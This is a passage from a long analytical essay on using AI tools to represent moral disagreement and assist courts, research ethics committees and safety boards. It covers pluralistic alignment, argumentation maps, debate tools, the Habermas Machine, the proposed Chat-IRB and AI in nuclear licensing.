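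A model might also learn to allow for moral doubt by imitating people who do. Cox thinks this is possible, but she doubts the model would do it in a principled way and sees a significant risk of distortion. Judges who act on moral doubt seldom say so in their opinions, so those opinions are a poor source for a model to learn from.

Rewording a question does not change how likely each moral view is or how much is at stake, so a model that changes its answer when the question is reworded is not weighing its uncertainty. Researchers could test whether a model weighs uncertainty by giving it the credences and scores from the deserter example and raising k in small steps. A model that always upheld the law would be following the favoured view. A model that maximised expected value would switch to striking the law down once k passed 0.3, whichever view the prompt described first. The judge could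 use the same calculation to learn how large B's stakes must be to change her ruling, but she would still have to decide whether they are that large.

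## How a tool can show disagreement that remains unresolved

A judge who compares the stakes under two moral views is dealing with her own doubt. A tool that advises a whole court or committee also has to present the disagreement between its members.

Suppose a research ethics committee must decide whether to allow a vaccine trial in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The volunteers understand the risks and have agreed to take them. A tool could answer the committee's question in at least four formats (the percentages are invented):

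| Format | What the committee would read | What the committee couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a caveat | Allow the trial, though some people would object | Who would object and why, and whose priorities produced the answer |
| A range of reasonable answers | The case for allowing it, the case for refusing it, and the case for allowing a smaller trial | How many people hold each view, and which views somebody left out |
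| A distribution | 60% of people would allow it and 40% would refuse | Their reasons, and whether groups of people differ |
| A map of premises and values | People who put the volunteers' welfare first refuse, and the rest allow it | How many people put welfare first, and how strongly they feel |

A single answer is the easiest to use, but it leaves out the most. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining people's positions into one recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed. If the tool adds a caveat, the committee learns that this has happened but not how.

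### Ranges and percentages

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make AI systems represent many people's values instead of an average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its main vocabulary. A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a utilitarian's. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as some population would. Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that the usual training on people's ratings makes models worse at matching a population's answers in this way.

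Their definition of a reasonable answer includes any answer supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with. This is looser than the standard for reasonable disagreement, which requires people to reason competently and in good faith. A tool built on this definition would list a popular view even if it is popular because many people have misread the evidence.

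*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes two measures for a list of views. Coverage measures what share of the views people actually support are on the list, and validity measures what share of the views on the list people actually support. If people hold four defensible views about the vaccine trial, and a tool lists three of them plus two that nobody supports, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both measures are necessary because a tool could improve its coverage by listing every view it can generate.

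A committee would probably find a range of answers with reasons more useful than percentages, but researchers have studied that format less. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursued and the people they used as a reference. Some papers counted more than once, and only four of the resulting 38 entries concerned Overton pluralism, the kind that presents a range of answers. None of the four checked whether a particular country or social group would recognize the listed views as its own. Newer research aims to produce such answers with less computation. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives, which an earlier system did using a group of models and another to summarize their answers.

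Percentages can mislead in ways that are hard to notice, even though they look more objective than a list. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall figure of 50% correctly. In another of their examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Its error is only 0.1 by a standard measure, but it leaves out the answer that one person in ten chose.

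### Whether models find the competing considerations

The quality of a list of views depends on how well the model notices what matters. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid. Another model checks which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets, so nobody has to decide which answer to the dilemma is correct.

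Fourteen models from 2025 met an average of 52.7% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, 47.9% of those for weighing the considerations against one another, and 81.1% of those for avoiding harmful advice. The paper's text gives the weighing average as 41.5%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual models. Scores for weighing ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for a large Qwen3 model. Skill at mathematics or coding did not predict a model's overall score.

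These figures describe the reasoning that models write before they answer. Some companies release only a summary of that reasoning, which may omit points the model considered. A score well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is poor, since experts' best arguments, about 500 words each, averaged 0.53 on the benchmark's overall score. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one side. All 14 models are now at least a year old.

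### Value-based argumentation

To map a disagreement, a tool needs to work out which conclusions follow from which values. Computer scientists had long modelled debates as networks in which some arguments attack others. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other standing arguments defeat all its attackers. Bench-Capon objected in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that moral and legal arguments can attack each other without either being defeated. For example, someone who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality may agree that enterprise deserves a reward, but think that equality matters more.

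Bench-Capon labelled each argument with the value it promotes and let each audience rank the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

The vaccine trial can be mapped with three arguments:

- (a) Run the trial, because it will protect public health.
- (b) Do not run it, because it endangers the volunteers' welfare.
- (c) The volunteers gave informed consent, and the committee should respect their autonomy.

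Arguments a and b attack each other, and c attacks b. If the committee ignores the values, every attack succeeds. Nothing attacks c, so it stands and defeats b. With b defeated, a stands too, so the tool recommends running the trial and gives no sign that people might disagree.

Suppose a committee member ranks welfare first, public health second and autonomy third. The attacks on b by a and c both fail, because she ranks welfare above the values that a and c promote. b's attack on a succeeds. She therefore accepts b and c and rejects a. She agrees that the volunteers consented, but doesn't think their consent justifies the danger.

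There are six ways to rank three values without ties:

| Ranking, highest first | Arguments that stand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, welfare, autonomy | a and c | Run the trial |
| Public health, autonomy, welfare | a and c | Run the trial |
| Autonomy, public health, welfare | a and c | Run the trial |
| Autonomy, welfare, public health | a and c | Run the trial |
| Welfare, public health, autonomy | b and c | Do not run it |
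| Welfare, autonomy, public health | b and c | Do not run it |

Argument c stands under all six rankings, a under four and b under two. In the fourth row, the trial goes ahead even though the volunteers' welfare ranks above public health, because consent defeats b and leaves nothing to oppose a.

The table counts rankings, not the people who hold them, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of people favour the trial. If eight of a committee's ten members put welfare first, eight will vote against the trial, even though two-thirds of the rankings favour it. The usual terminology makes rankings and people easier to confuse. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) explains that researchers call each ranking an "audience", even if nobody holds it. Rankings also leave out how much is at stake. A member who puts welfare first would have to reject the trial whether the infection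 was likely to cause a headache or a death.

Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it stands under every ranking. The term overstates c's position, since c stands only because nobody has added an attack on it to the map. Suppose a member discovers that the consent form left out a serious risk. Bench-Capon lets a factual argument defeat any other, whatever the audience's values, so this one defeats c under all six rankings. But only the fourth row changes its result, and three rankings still favour the trial. Almost any real committee would refuse to infect people who had not been told the risks. The map gives a different result because c appears only as a reply to b, and nobody entered the argument that research without informed consent is wrong in itself.

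The method is most useful when it reveals agreement people hadn't noticed. In Bench-Capon's main example, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin by accident, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of hers. Once the map includes the argument that Carla's life depends on the insulin too, Hal must replace what he took, whether people rank life or property first. Without that argument, it seems that people who value life over property should excuse him from replacing it if he is poor.

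If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, the agreement disappears and the ranking matters again. Bench-Capon also explains which arguments someone can add to a map to change a result they dislike. Lawyers do this openly in every case, but a committee might not notice if the company that built its tool had done it.

### Tools that map a disagreement

*AF-XRAY* (Xia and Bowers, 2025) presents a tool for legal arguments that starts from the undecided points instead of the values. It shows which arguments stand, which fall and which remain undecided, then finds the smallest sets of attacks a user would have to set aside to settle the undecided ones. The example is *Pierson v. Post*, an old New York case about who owned a fox that one man was hunting when another killed it. One argument is that chasing an animal isn't enough to own it, and another is that a hunter needn't have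 physically seized it. Each attacks the other, so a judge has to set one of the attacks aside, and the tool shows her exactly where that choice lies. Xia and Bowers offer the tool as a demonstration and report no tests on users or a benchmark.

A person has to draw the network of arguments before using AF-XRAY. *TruthSplit*, by Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), starts from ordinary text. It separates an argument into a claim, premises and unstated assumptions, then uses a language model to work out how people with different worldviews would respond. It has six built-in worldviews, including libertarian, religious-conservative and communist. The tool sorts the resulting conflicts by whether people hold different values, rank shared values differently, define a word such as "freedom" differently or make different assumptions about the world. This sorting would help a committee, because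 evidence can settle some disputes about assumptions but not a dispute about how to rank values.

Stieger and colleagues tested TruthSplit on three philosophy students and 52 other people. The larger group rated their understanding of its account of the disagreement at 4.07 out of 5. The study measured whether people found the tool clear and usable, not whether its explanations were correct. All the participants described themselves as politically centrist, so no self-described libertarian or communist checked whether the tool had represented them fairly. When the philosophy students rated how important various ideas were to each worldview, their ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. They disagreed enough about what a worldview contains that a committee should treat the tool's version as one possible interpretation.

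In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) use disagreement between models to decide when a person should take over. They gave one model five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The five versions decided whether to keep or remove 600 social media comments. If the versions reason alike but reach different decisions, Wawer and Chudziak infer that the versions are weighing the same considerations differently, and the system sends the case to a person. If the versions differ in both reasoning and decisions, the system looks for more context first.

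They checked this against existing labels from human annotators and did not test it on moderators. The results support only part of the idea:

| The five versions | Comments | Disagreement among human annotators (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, for different reasons | 118 | 0.351 |
| Agreed, for similar reasons | 24 | 0.638 |
| Disagreed, with different reasoning | 382 | 0.751 |
| Disagreed, with similar reasoning | 76 | 0.782 |

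People disagreed more about the comments that divided the model. But the two kinds of disagreement, which the system handles differently, scored almost the same. The second row is more worrying because the system would normally decide those cases automatically, although people disagreed about them nearly as much as about the ones it would send to a human. That figure may be unreliable because it comes from only 24 comments, but a court shouldn't assume that a question is uncontroversial because several copies of one model agree.

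### Tools that argue the other side

Some tools simulate a disagreement instead of mapping it. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built one for residents who want a say in whether their county should allow a data centre. A language model plays an "Environmental Advocate" and a "Corporate Executive", who receive the same evidence and argue about it. The tool then lists the evidence they share, how each interprets it and what information is missing.

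Models that play opposing parts can drift into saying the same thing. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues measured this with a score called Non-Collapse, the share of exchanges in which the two characters interpreted the evidence in meaningfully different ways. They did so in 11 of 12 exchanges when the advocate spoke first and in 9 of 12 when the executive did. With a stricter model as the judge, the score was 10 of 12 in both orders. A character that offers a different interpretation can still be inaccurate. When tested alone, the executive answered 85% of the sub-questions from the expected evidence, against 100% for the advocate, because it left out evidence that conflicted with its role. It also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims found in the tests of the characters.

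The researchers also tested EJAI with 15 people preparing for a simulated town hall meeting. Some found it a good rehearsal for a real argument, while one called the characters "stock" characters. Participants checked the AI's claims more often than they did with an ordinary chatbot, but referred to local testimony less often. The sample was too small to show whether the characters caused either difference.

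*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a tool that argues with one person at a time. The user first explains a view on a subject such as abortion and confirms the tool's summary of it. Before the argument begins, a separate model writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including the commitments that person would never give up. Fixing the profile in advance is meant to keep the opponent from gradually adopting the user's framing, a form of sycophancy that would make it useless as a critic. The opponent also tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which value should come first.

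Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026. They worried, among other things, that users might argue only to win or come away more entrenched. Nobody has yet run a controlled study of its effects. It would suit a judge who wants to understand her own position better, but it supplies only one opponent, and most contested value questions have more than two sides.

### Agreement on wording

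The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, instead aims to draft statements that people with opposing views can all endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the best statements. The members rank these themselves and criticize the winner. The system then revises it, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

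*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%. Groups were less divided after the process. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. The researchers replicated their findings with a demographically representative sample.

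Critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think that on the most divisive moral questions, where both sides have coherent values, expecting people to converge is unrealistic and often inappropriate. They also point out that when a chatbot tries to moderate people's opinions, someone who moves towards the middle of a scale may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine.

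Defenders can answer that people in the experiments read the statements, criticized them and voted for them freely, and that a group which finds unexpected common ground has learned something. That is a fair answer for a citizens' assembly trying to find out what its members share, but it is less convincing for a body that has to decide a case. Everyone on the ethics committee could endorse the statement "volunteers should face only acceptable risks" and still be as divided over the vaccine trial as before.

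Vague wording can hide disagreement in court rulings made without AI too. In 1955 a unanimous US Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Judges who wanted quick action and judges who feared resistance could both accept that phrase, and many school districts used its vagueness to delay for years.

Asking each member privately how an agreed statement applies to a particular case can show whether the statement resolved their disagreement or hid it. If their answers still divide the same way as before, they have agreed only on the wording. Other tools avoid this problem by keeping the divisions visible. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Pol.is groups people by how they voted, so a reader can see who disagrees with whom, but not why.

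### False balance and the limits of the list

Showing several views can make a weak one look as respectable as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that models in 2024 did this poorly. Neither support nor certainty can establish which side of a contested value question is right.

EJAI shows how balance can mislead even when both sides hold sincere views. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues warn that a debate between two characters can make the claims of a company and the people living beside its data centre seem equally weighty, although the company has more power and the residents bear more of the harm. They also drew on 77 corporate reports and disclosures but only 44 public comments.

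A tool that maps the premises behind each view can avoid some of the false balance that a list of opinions can create. If a view depends on a factual mistake, the tool can show that the view fails once the mistake is corrected, however people rank the values. The objection about false balance is therefore strongest against tools that present opinions without their premises. It is weaker where people accept the same facts but rank values differently, because leaving out one side would hide a real disagreement.

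Somebody has to decide which values belong on the map. Few people today would want a court's tool to list racial purity as a value for judges to rank, but the method doesn't exclude it. Requiring a minimum level of public support doesn't solve this. In *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which the court abandoned in *Brown*, seven justices upheld segregation and only John Marshall Harlan dissented. A tool that showed only views with substantial support among the justices would have left out his dissent.

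This objection is correct, but it applies to every format. A tool that gives one answer also excludes views, and readers cannot tell which. A list at least lets someone object to an omission. Courts can also reduce the tool's power over the list by building the list from arguments filed by the parties and outside groups, and by letting either side add to it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report who proposed the views in a test, who judged them defensible and how those judges handled their own disagreements. A court could reasonably demand the same information from a company selling it a tool.

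### The published dissent

A body that must decide has to do more than display the views. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) is named after a management practice in which people who still disagree commit to a decision anyway. It proposes ways to measure how far a decision satisfies each member. In the opening example, a member's satisfaction is the share of items on which the decision matches their own view.

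Using this measure to choose an outcome can leave the main question undecided. In the vaccine trial, suppose one member accepts arguments a and c, and another accepts b and c. Running the trial satisfies one of them completely and the other by only 1/3. Endorsing c alone satisfies each by 2/3, so a tool designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied member would choose it. The committee would then have agreed that the volunteers consented, but not decided whether to run the trial.

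Judges in many countries have long used a better solution. They decide by majority and publish the dissent. A reader of the opinions in *Trop v. Dulles* can learn that Albert Trop kept his citizenship, that the vote was five to four, and why each side voted as it did. The reader can also see that the majority was divided, because Justice William Brennan, who supplied the fifth vote, did not join Warren's opinion about cruelty. Brennan thought the penalty had too little to do with Congress's power to wage war, so a summary reporting that five justices found the punishment cruel would have been wrong.

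Published opinions therefore combine much of what the four formats offer separately. They give one answer, the number of judges on each side and the reasons, and a careful reader can work out which premise each judge rejected. But they include only the views of the judges who sat, who may be much alike. A judge who disagrees may decide a dissent isn't worth writing, and some courts, including the European Union's Court of Justice, do not publish dissents.

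Re's proposal for an automatic AI dissent would fill some of these gaps. But readers of a human dissent also learn that someone who heard the case was unpersuaded and willing to sign a statement saying so. A model can write an equally good argument for a position that nobody holds, so a court that publishes an AI dissent should label it as AI-written and not count it as a vote.

A committee could use a tool to help its members state their dissents more precisely. Someone who votes against a vaccine trial could record that she accepts the volunteers' consent as genuine but gives more weight to their welfare. If the researchers later propose a much safer version, the committee will know to revisit her objection about welfare.

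## Whether ethics committees and safety boards differ from courts

A judge who thinks her colleagues have undervalued somebody's welfare can publish a dissent. On a research ethics committee, the same objection usually ends up in minutes that outsiders never read. Courts also differ from committees and boards in who sits on them and how much their earlier decisions count:

| | US appeals court | US research ethics committee | Drug trial monitoring board | US reactor safety committee |
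|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Judges | At least five people, including a scientist, a non-scientist and an outsider | Mostly doctors and statisticians | Mostly engineers and scientists |
| Deliberation | Private, usually after public argument | Usually private | Private, with results the researchers can't see | Mostly public |
| Earlier decisions | Often binding | Not binding, and often hard to find | Rarely relevant | Not binding |
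| Power | Decides the case | Can refuse a study, and its institution can't overrule it | Advises the trial's sponsor | Advises the regulator |
| Reasons | Written opinion | Written reasons for a refusal | Brief recommendation | Public letter |

Hospital ethics committees resemble the research committees in their mixed membership and private meetings, but they usually only advise.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is unusually open. Its letters to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published on the NRC's website, show that it hears from the public and keeps a transcript. Its letter about new licensing rules, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), sets out numbered conclusions, though closed subcommittee meetings preceded it.

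### Which arguments carry over

The complaint that outcomes depend on who happens to decide the case applies at least as strongly to ethics committees as to courts. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, report that committees send some studies to a full meeting but exempt very similar ones or give them a quick review. An American researcher usually can't appeal to a higher committee, so nothing makes the committees apply consistent standards. But some of the variation is deliberate. Institutions keep committees local partly because communities differ over how much risk is acceptable and how researchers should ask for consent.

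The dispute between formalists and realists hardly arises for research ethics committees, because the rules require members to make value judgments. Under US regulations, they must decide whether a study's risks are "reasonable" in relation to its benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. An AI ethics reviewer sold as value-free would therefore be unsuited to the task.

The argument for a human hearing is weaker for ethics committees than for courts, because the people who will take part in a study never appear before the committee. But their absence makes false certainty more dangerous. If a model misleads a judge, the losing side's lawyer has a strong reason to expose the mistake. In an ethics committee, the only outsider who speaks is often the researcher, who wants the study approved.

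A researcher applying to an ethics committee may have used AI herself. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, quotes Thomas Harter, a committee chair who has begun to see applications that AI seems to have written. Harter worries that researchers leave ethical errors for the committee to catch, while the committee trusts the researchers to get the science right. If both use the same model, it may miss the same problem when the application is written and again when it is reviewed.

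An official who receives a safety board's advice takes it as the considered view of people who know the subject. If the board's members have merely passed on a model's output, the official is relying on AI without knowing it. This is a reason for an advisory board not to rely on AI more freely than a court does, even though someone else makes the decision.

### What Chat-IRB would do

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose an AI adviser built for a single institutional review board (IRB), a type of research ethics committee. Developers would train a general model further, first on regulations, guidance and scholarship about research ethics, then on one institution's records, including past applications, decision letters and minutes. A search program would add relevant rules and earlier decisions to each question, much as JudgeGPT's does in Pakistan.

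The tool would check each application for missing information and possible breaches of the rules, and suggest full committee review, a quicker review or an exemption. It would then write a preliminary report with a summary, relevant past decisions and a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. Members could ask it questions during their meeting. It would also compare their proposed decision with past ones and with guidelines, and if it found a departure, prompt them to justify or reconsider the decision. Humans would make the difficult judgments and every final decision.

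Even the screening involves some judgment. Under US rules, a study can often avoid review by the full committee if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of social research, such as damage to someone's reputation, are often subjective. If the tool recommends an exemption and the staff agree, the committee members most likely to object may never see the study.

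The proposal also needs good records, but it is partly meant to fix committees' poor record-keeping. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that committees often document their reasoning badly and have no searchable record of past decisions. US rules require minutes to give the basis for refusing a study or demanding changes, but not for approving one unless members disputed something. Training data drawn from such minutes would therefore contain many reasons to object and few reasons to approve.

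Porsdam Mann and colleagues also suggest that training on past decisions would partly address the worry that a model lacks empathy, because human empathy went into those decisions. That seems optimistic, because minutes may record the committee's conclusion but rarely describe a member imagining what it would be like to be a patient in the trial.

### How a consistency check can entrench a choice

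Suppose a committee voted five to four in 2018 to refuse a trial that would have infected healthy volunteers, because the majority put the volunteers' welfare above their freedom to take the risk. The database entry reads "refused, excessive risk". In 2027, different members are inclined to approve a similar application. The tool correctly flags a departure from past practice and prompts them for a justification. It would not do so if they wanted to refuse again, so a single vote in 2018 has made approval harder than refusal.

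The effect can build up. Suppose that without the prompt, the new members would be equally likely to approve or refuse each trial of this kind, and that the prompt makes them reverse 30% of decisions that depart from an earlier one. After one refusal, the chance of another rises from 50% to 65%, because 30% of the approvals become refusals. The database may then hold two refusals, which makes the next prompt look more authoritative. The committee becomes more consistent without anyone finding a new reason to refuse.

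The plan for training the model could add to this. Evaluators would judge its accuracy partly by comparing its answers with earlier decisions, which has the same weakness as using the Supreme Court's votes to grade Claude. After launch, developers would retrain it using cases where its answer differed from the committee's final decision. If members had deferred to it when it was wrong, its errors would be treated as correct.

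Courts follow precedent too, and it is usually useful to ask people to explain why they are departing from it. But courts publish their reasons, and sometimes a dissent, so lawyers can argue that a new case is different, and a higher court can overrule the precedent. Later committee members who have only a one-line database entry have much less to argue with.

Joel Seah, who co-proposed Chat-IRB, accepts some of this in SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB?*. Seah prefers "decision summary" to "precedent", because committees should be free to depart from past decisions for good reasons and to disregard mistaken ones. Institutions would audit their records and flag biased decisions to the model and its users. Seah also suggests a national database of anonymized decisions, which could help committees agree on a reasonable standard of protection.

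An audit is better at detecting bias than at judging values. The majority in 2018 may have ranked welfare above autonomy without being biased or mistaken. A national database could show that their ranking was unusual, but not that it was wrong. A fairer tool would report how close the 2018 vote was and which value decided it, and would prompt the committee to give reasons for following or departing from that decision.

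### Clerical checks and judgments about risk

AI has done well on clerical checks of research ethics applications. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI tools from 2024, since replaced, on six clinical trial applications. The researchers used 32 standard questions to check whether the information sheets for participants met the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers, who did not know which tool had written which answer, rated the results:

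| Tool | Average processing time | Answers rated "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 minutes | 77.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.6 minutes | 56.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.3 minutes | 45.2% |

Claude also fabricated the least and found the most departures from the guidance. A person can check these findings against the document, for instance by looking at whether an information sheet includes a contact for participants.

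Appalachian State University has used a similar tool since June 2025. Researchers upload a draft application and get comments on inconsistencies and unclear passages before they submit it. The university says that more than 80% of its applications need some editing, so even basic proofreading could save time. But the tool also comments on risk assessment and on whether a study might qualify for exemption, and these judgments can depend on values.

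Models and people agree less as questions become harder. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared their answers on a checklist for reporting medical studies. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two reviewers always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce. Models and human reviewers scored 1 on standard formatting. Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer scored -0.25, worse than chance, on an item about participants who had dropped out, although that item concerns good reporting rather than values.

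The evidence on judgments about risk is older and weaker. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (2024), Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave four models seven case studies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that every model found several ethical problems in each case, but that the study also reported important omissions. In a blog post, *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024), Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan write that using several prompts improved the answers on whether a placebo group was suitable and what risks participants faced.

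Once a risk has been found, an ethics committee must still decide whether it is acceptable. For example, a model may identify that patients in a placebo group would go six months without treatment, but the committee must decide whether that is too long to ask sick people to wait for the sake of future patients. Despite its title, *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms* (2024) focused on drafting committee procedures rather than on such decisions, and it checked the answers against existing guidelines. The medical ethics audit found that models' answers differ on research ethics too.

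Porsdam Mann and colleagues called for pilot studies in 2025, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published results from a full Chat-IRB. British officials are still considering the idea for animal research. *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a February letter from the Animals in Science Committee to a minister, lists possible uses ranging from taking minutes to making an initial harm-benefit analysis, and declines to endorse any without further investigation. Anyone who was at the meeting can correct the minutes, but weighing an animal's suffering against a possible medical benefit is the main question that the reviewers exist to decide.

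### AI in nuclear licensing

The best-documented safety example comes from the US nuclear industry. Most of the published evidence there is about AI that prepares documents for reviewers. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Department of Energy (DOE), two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar. Everstar's tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The DOE says this would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter thought it was about what one would expect of a first draft.

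The tool had some trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Operators keep a reactor within its operating range from day to day, and the safety limit is a point outside that range that the reactor must never pass. The gap between the two is a margin for error. Engineers can measure how fuel behaves at different temperatures, but choosing the margin also means deciding how much risk from the remaining uncertainty the plant's neighbours should bear.

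In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publicly set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death. An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. An AI model could help engineers estimate whether a design meets that goal, but no calculation can show that 0.1% is a better choice than 0.01%, or that using an average is fair to the people living closest to the reactor.

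AI companies now want nuclear power for their data centres, which has sharpened disagreement over who bears the risk and who benefits. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute in 2025, object that the plan exposes the public to more radiation risk without a clear benefit to justify it. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them. Someone who expects AI to bring large medical advances could accept the same estimate of the risk but would weigh the benefit differently.

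The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a test that went less smoothly than Everstar's. The drafting tool successfully drew on a single store of engineering data, but its developers had to work in a government cloud system with few suitable models.

The NRC also uses AI. One of its officials says AI is cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC says AI strengthens the review of complex applications in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which is titled after the term a recent executive order prescribes for AI. Speed matters to the agency because a 2025 executive order directed it to set deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions.

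The NRC has also narrowed its advisory committee's reviews to "novel and noteworthy issues". If staff used AI to choose those issues by looking for differences from earlier applications, a doubtful assumption that a new application shared with the earlier ones would never reach the committee. That would entrench an old choice, much as Chat-IRB's consistency check could.

### Boards with almost no evidence

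The nuclear cases show that AI can speed up paperwork, but not how it affects a board's judgment about acceptable risk. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a safety board's decisions with and without a language model, whether the board monitors drug trials, reviews dangerous biological research or advises AI companies.

A few bodies have begun using AI or setting rules for it. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) reports that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors safety at US nuclear weapons sites, issued a directive in December 2025 on using generative AI "without undue risks". The US Food and Drug Administration has used an AI tool to speed up drug approval decisions. According to the Animals in Science Committee's letter, critics responded with warnings about invented information. Those warnings are a reason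 to check the tool's facts, but they are not much evidence of how reviewers weighed any drug's harms and benefits.

A trial monitoring board would face that problem. If an experimental drug looks promising halfway through a trial, stopping early lets the patients on placebo switch to it, while continuing gives future patients a more reliable answer. A model could calculate how much more reliable the answer would be, but not how much risk today's patients should take to benefit future patients. A board advising an AI company would have a further difficulty if it consulted the company's own model about whether to release that model's successor.

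### One tool on a mixed board

Mixed membership is a safeguard because people with different backgrounds notice different things. A statistician may see that a study is too small to show anything, and a retired bus driver may see that the consent form is impossible to understand. If members start from the same AI summary, they may all miss what it leaves out.

Defenders of AI tools can reply that many boards already miss problems. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American committees have "an office of one", and that many have no research ethicist or moral philosopher. The Animals in Science Committee reports heavy workloads at many of Britain's animal research review bodies. The Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* reports that UK research ethics committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. A tired committee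 may well overlook a problem that software would flag.

Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose each attentive member has a 40% chance of noticing a particular problem, independently of the others, and the tool has an 80% chance. The table gives the chance that somebody catches it:

| Board | No tool | Members check only what the tool flags | Members read first, then use the tool |
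|---|---|---|---|
| Five attentive members | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| One attentive member | 40% | 80% | 88% |

Relying on the tool makes the first board worse and the second twice as good. Real members miss some of the same things, so five people with similar training would do worse than 92% and have more to gain from a tool.

Both boards do best when members read the application before the tool's report. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output first may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the tool may be unable to detect the problem. Human review would start from Chat-IRB's preliminary report. A committee could reduce this risk by having members write down their concerns before they open the report.

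Seah raises the possibility that a committee with little ethical expertise should defer somewhat to a tool that has proved reliable, since a short training course is unlikely to make anyone an expert in ethics. But Seah also notes that committee members without training in ethics may not recognize a bad moral argument, so the committees that would gain most from the tool are the least able to check it. Doctors are in a better position with AI diagnoses, because they can often tell when one makes no sense.

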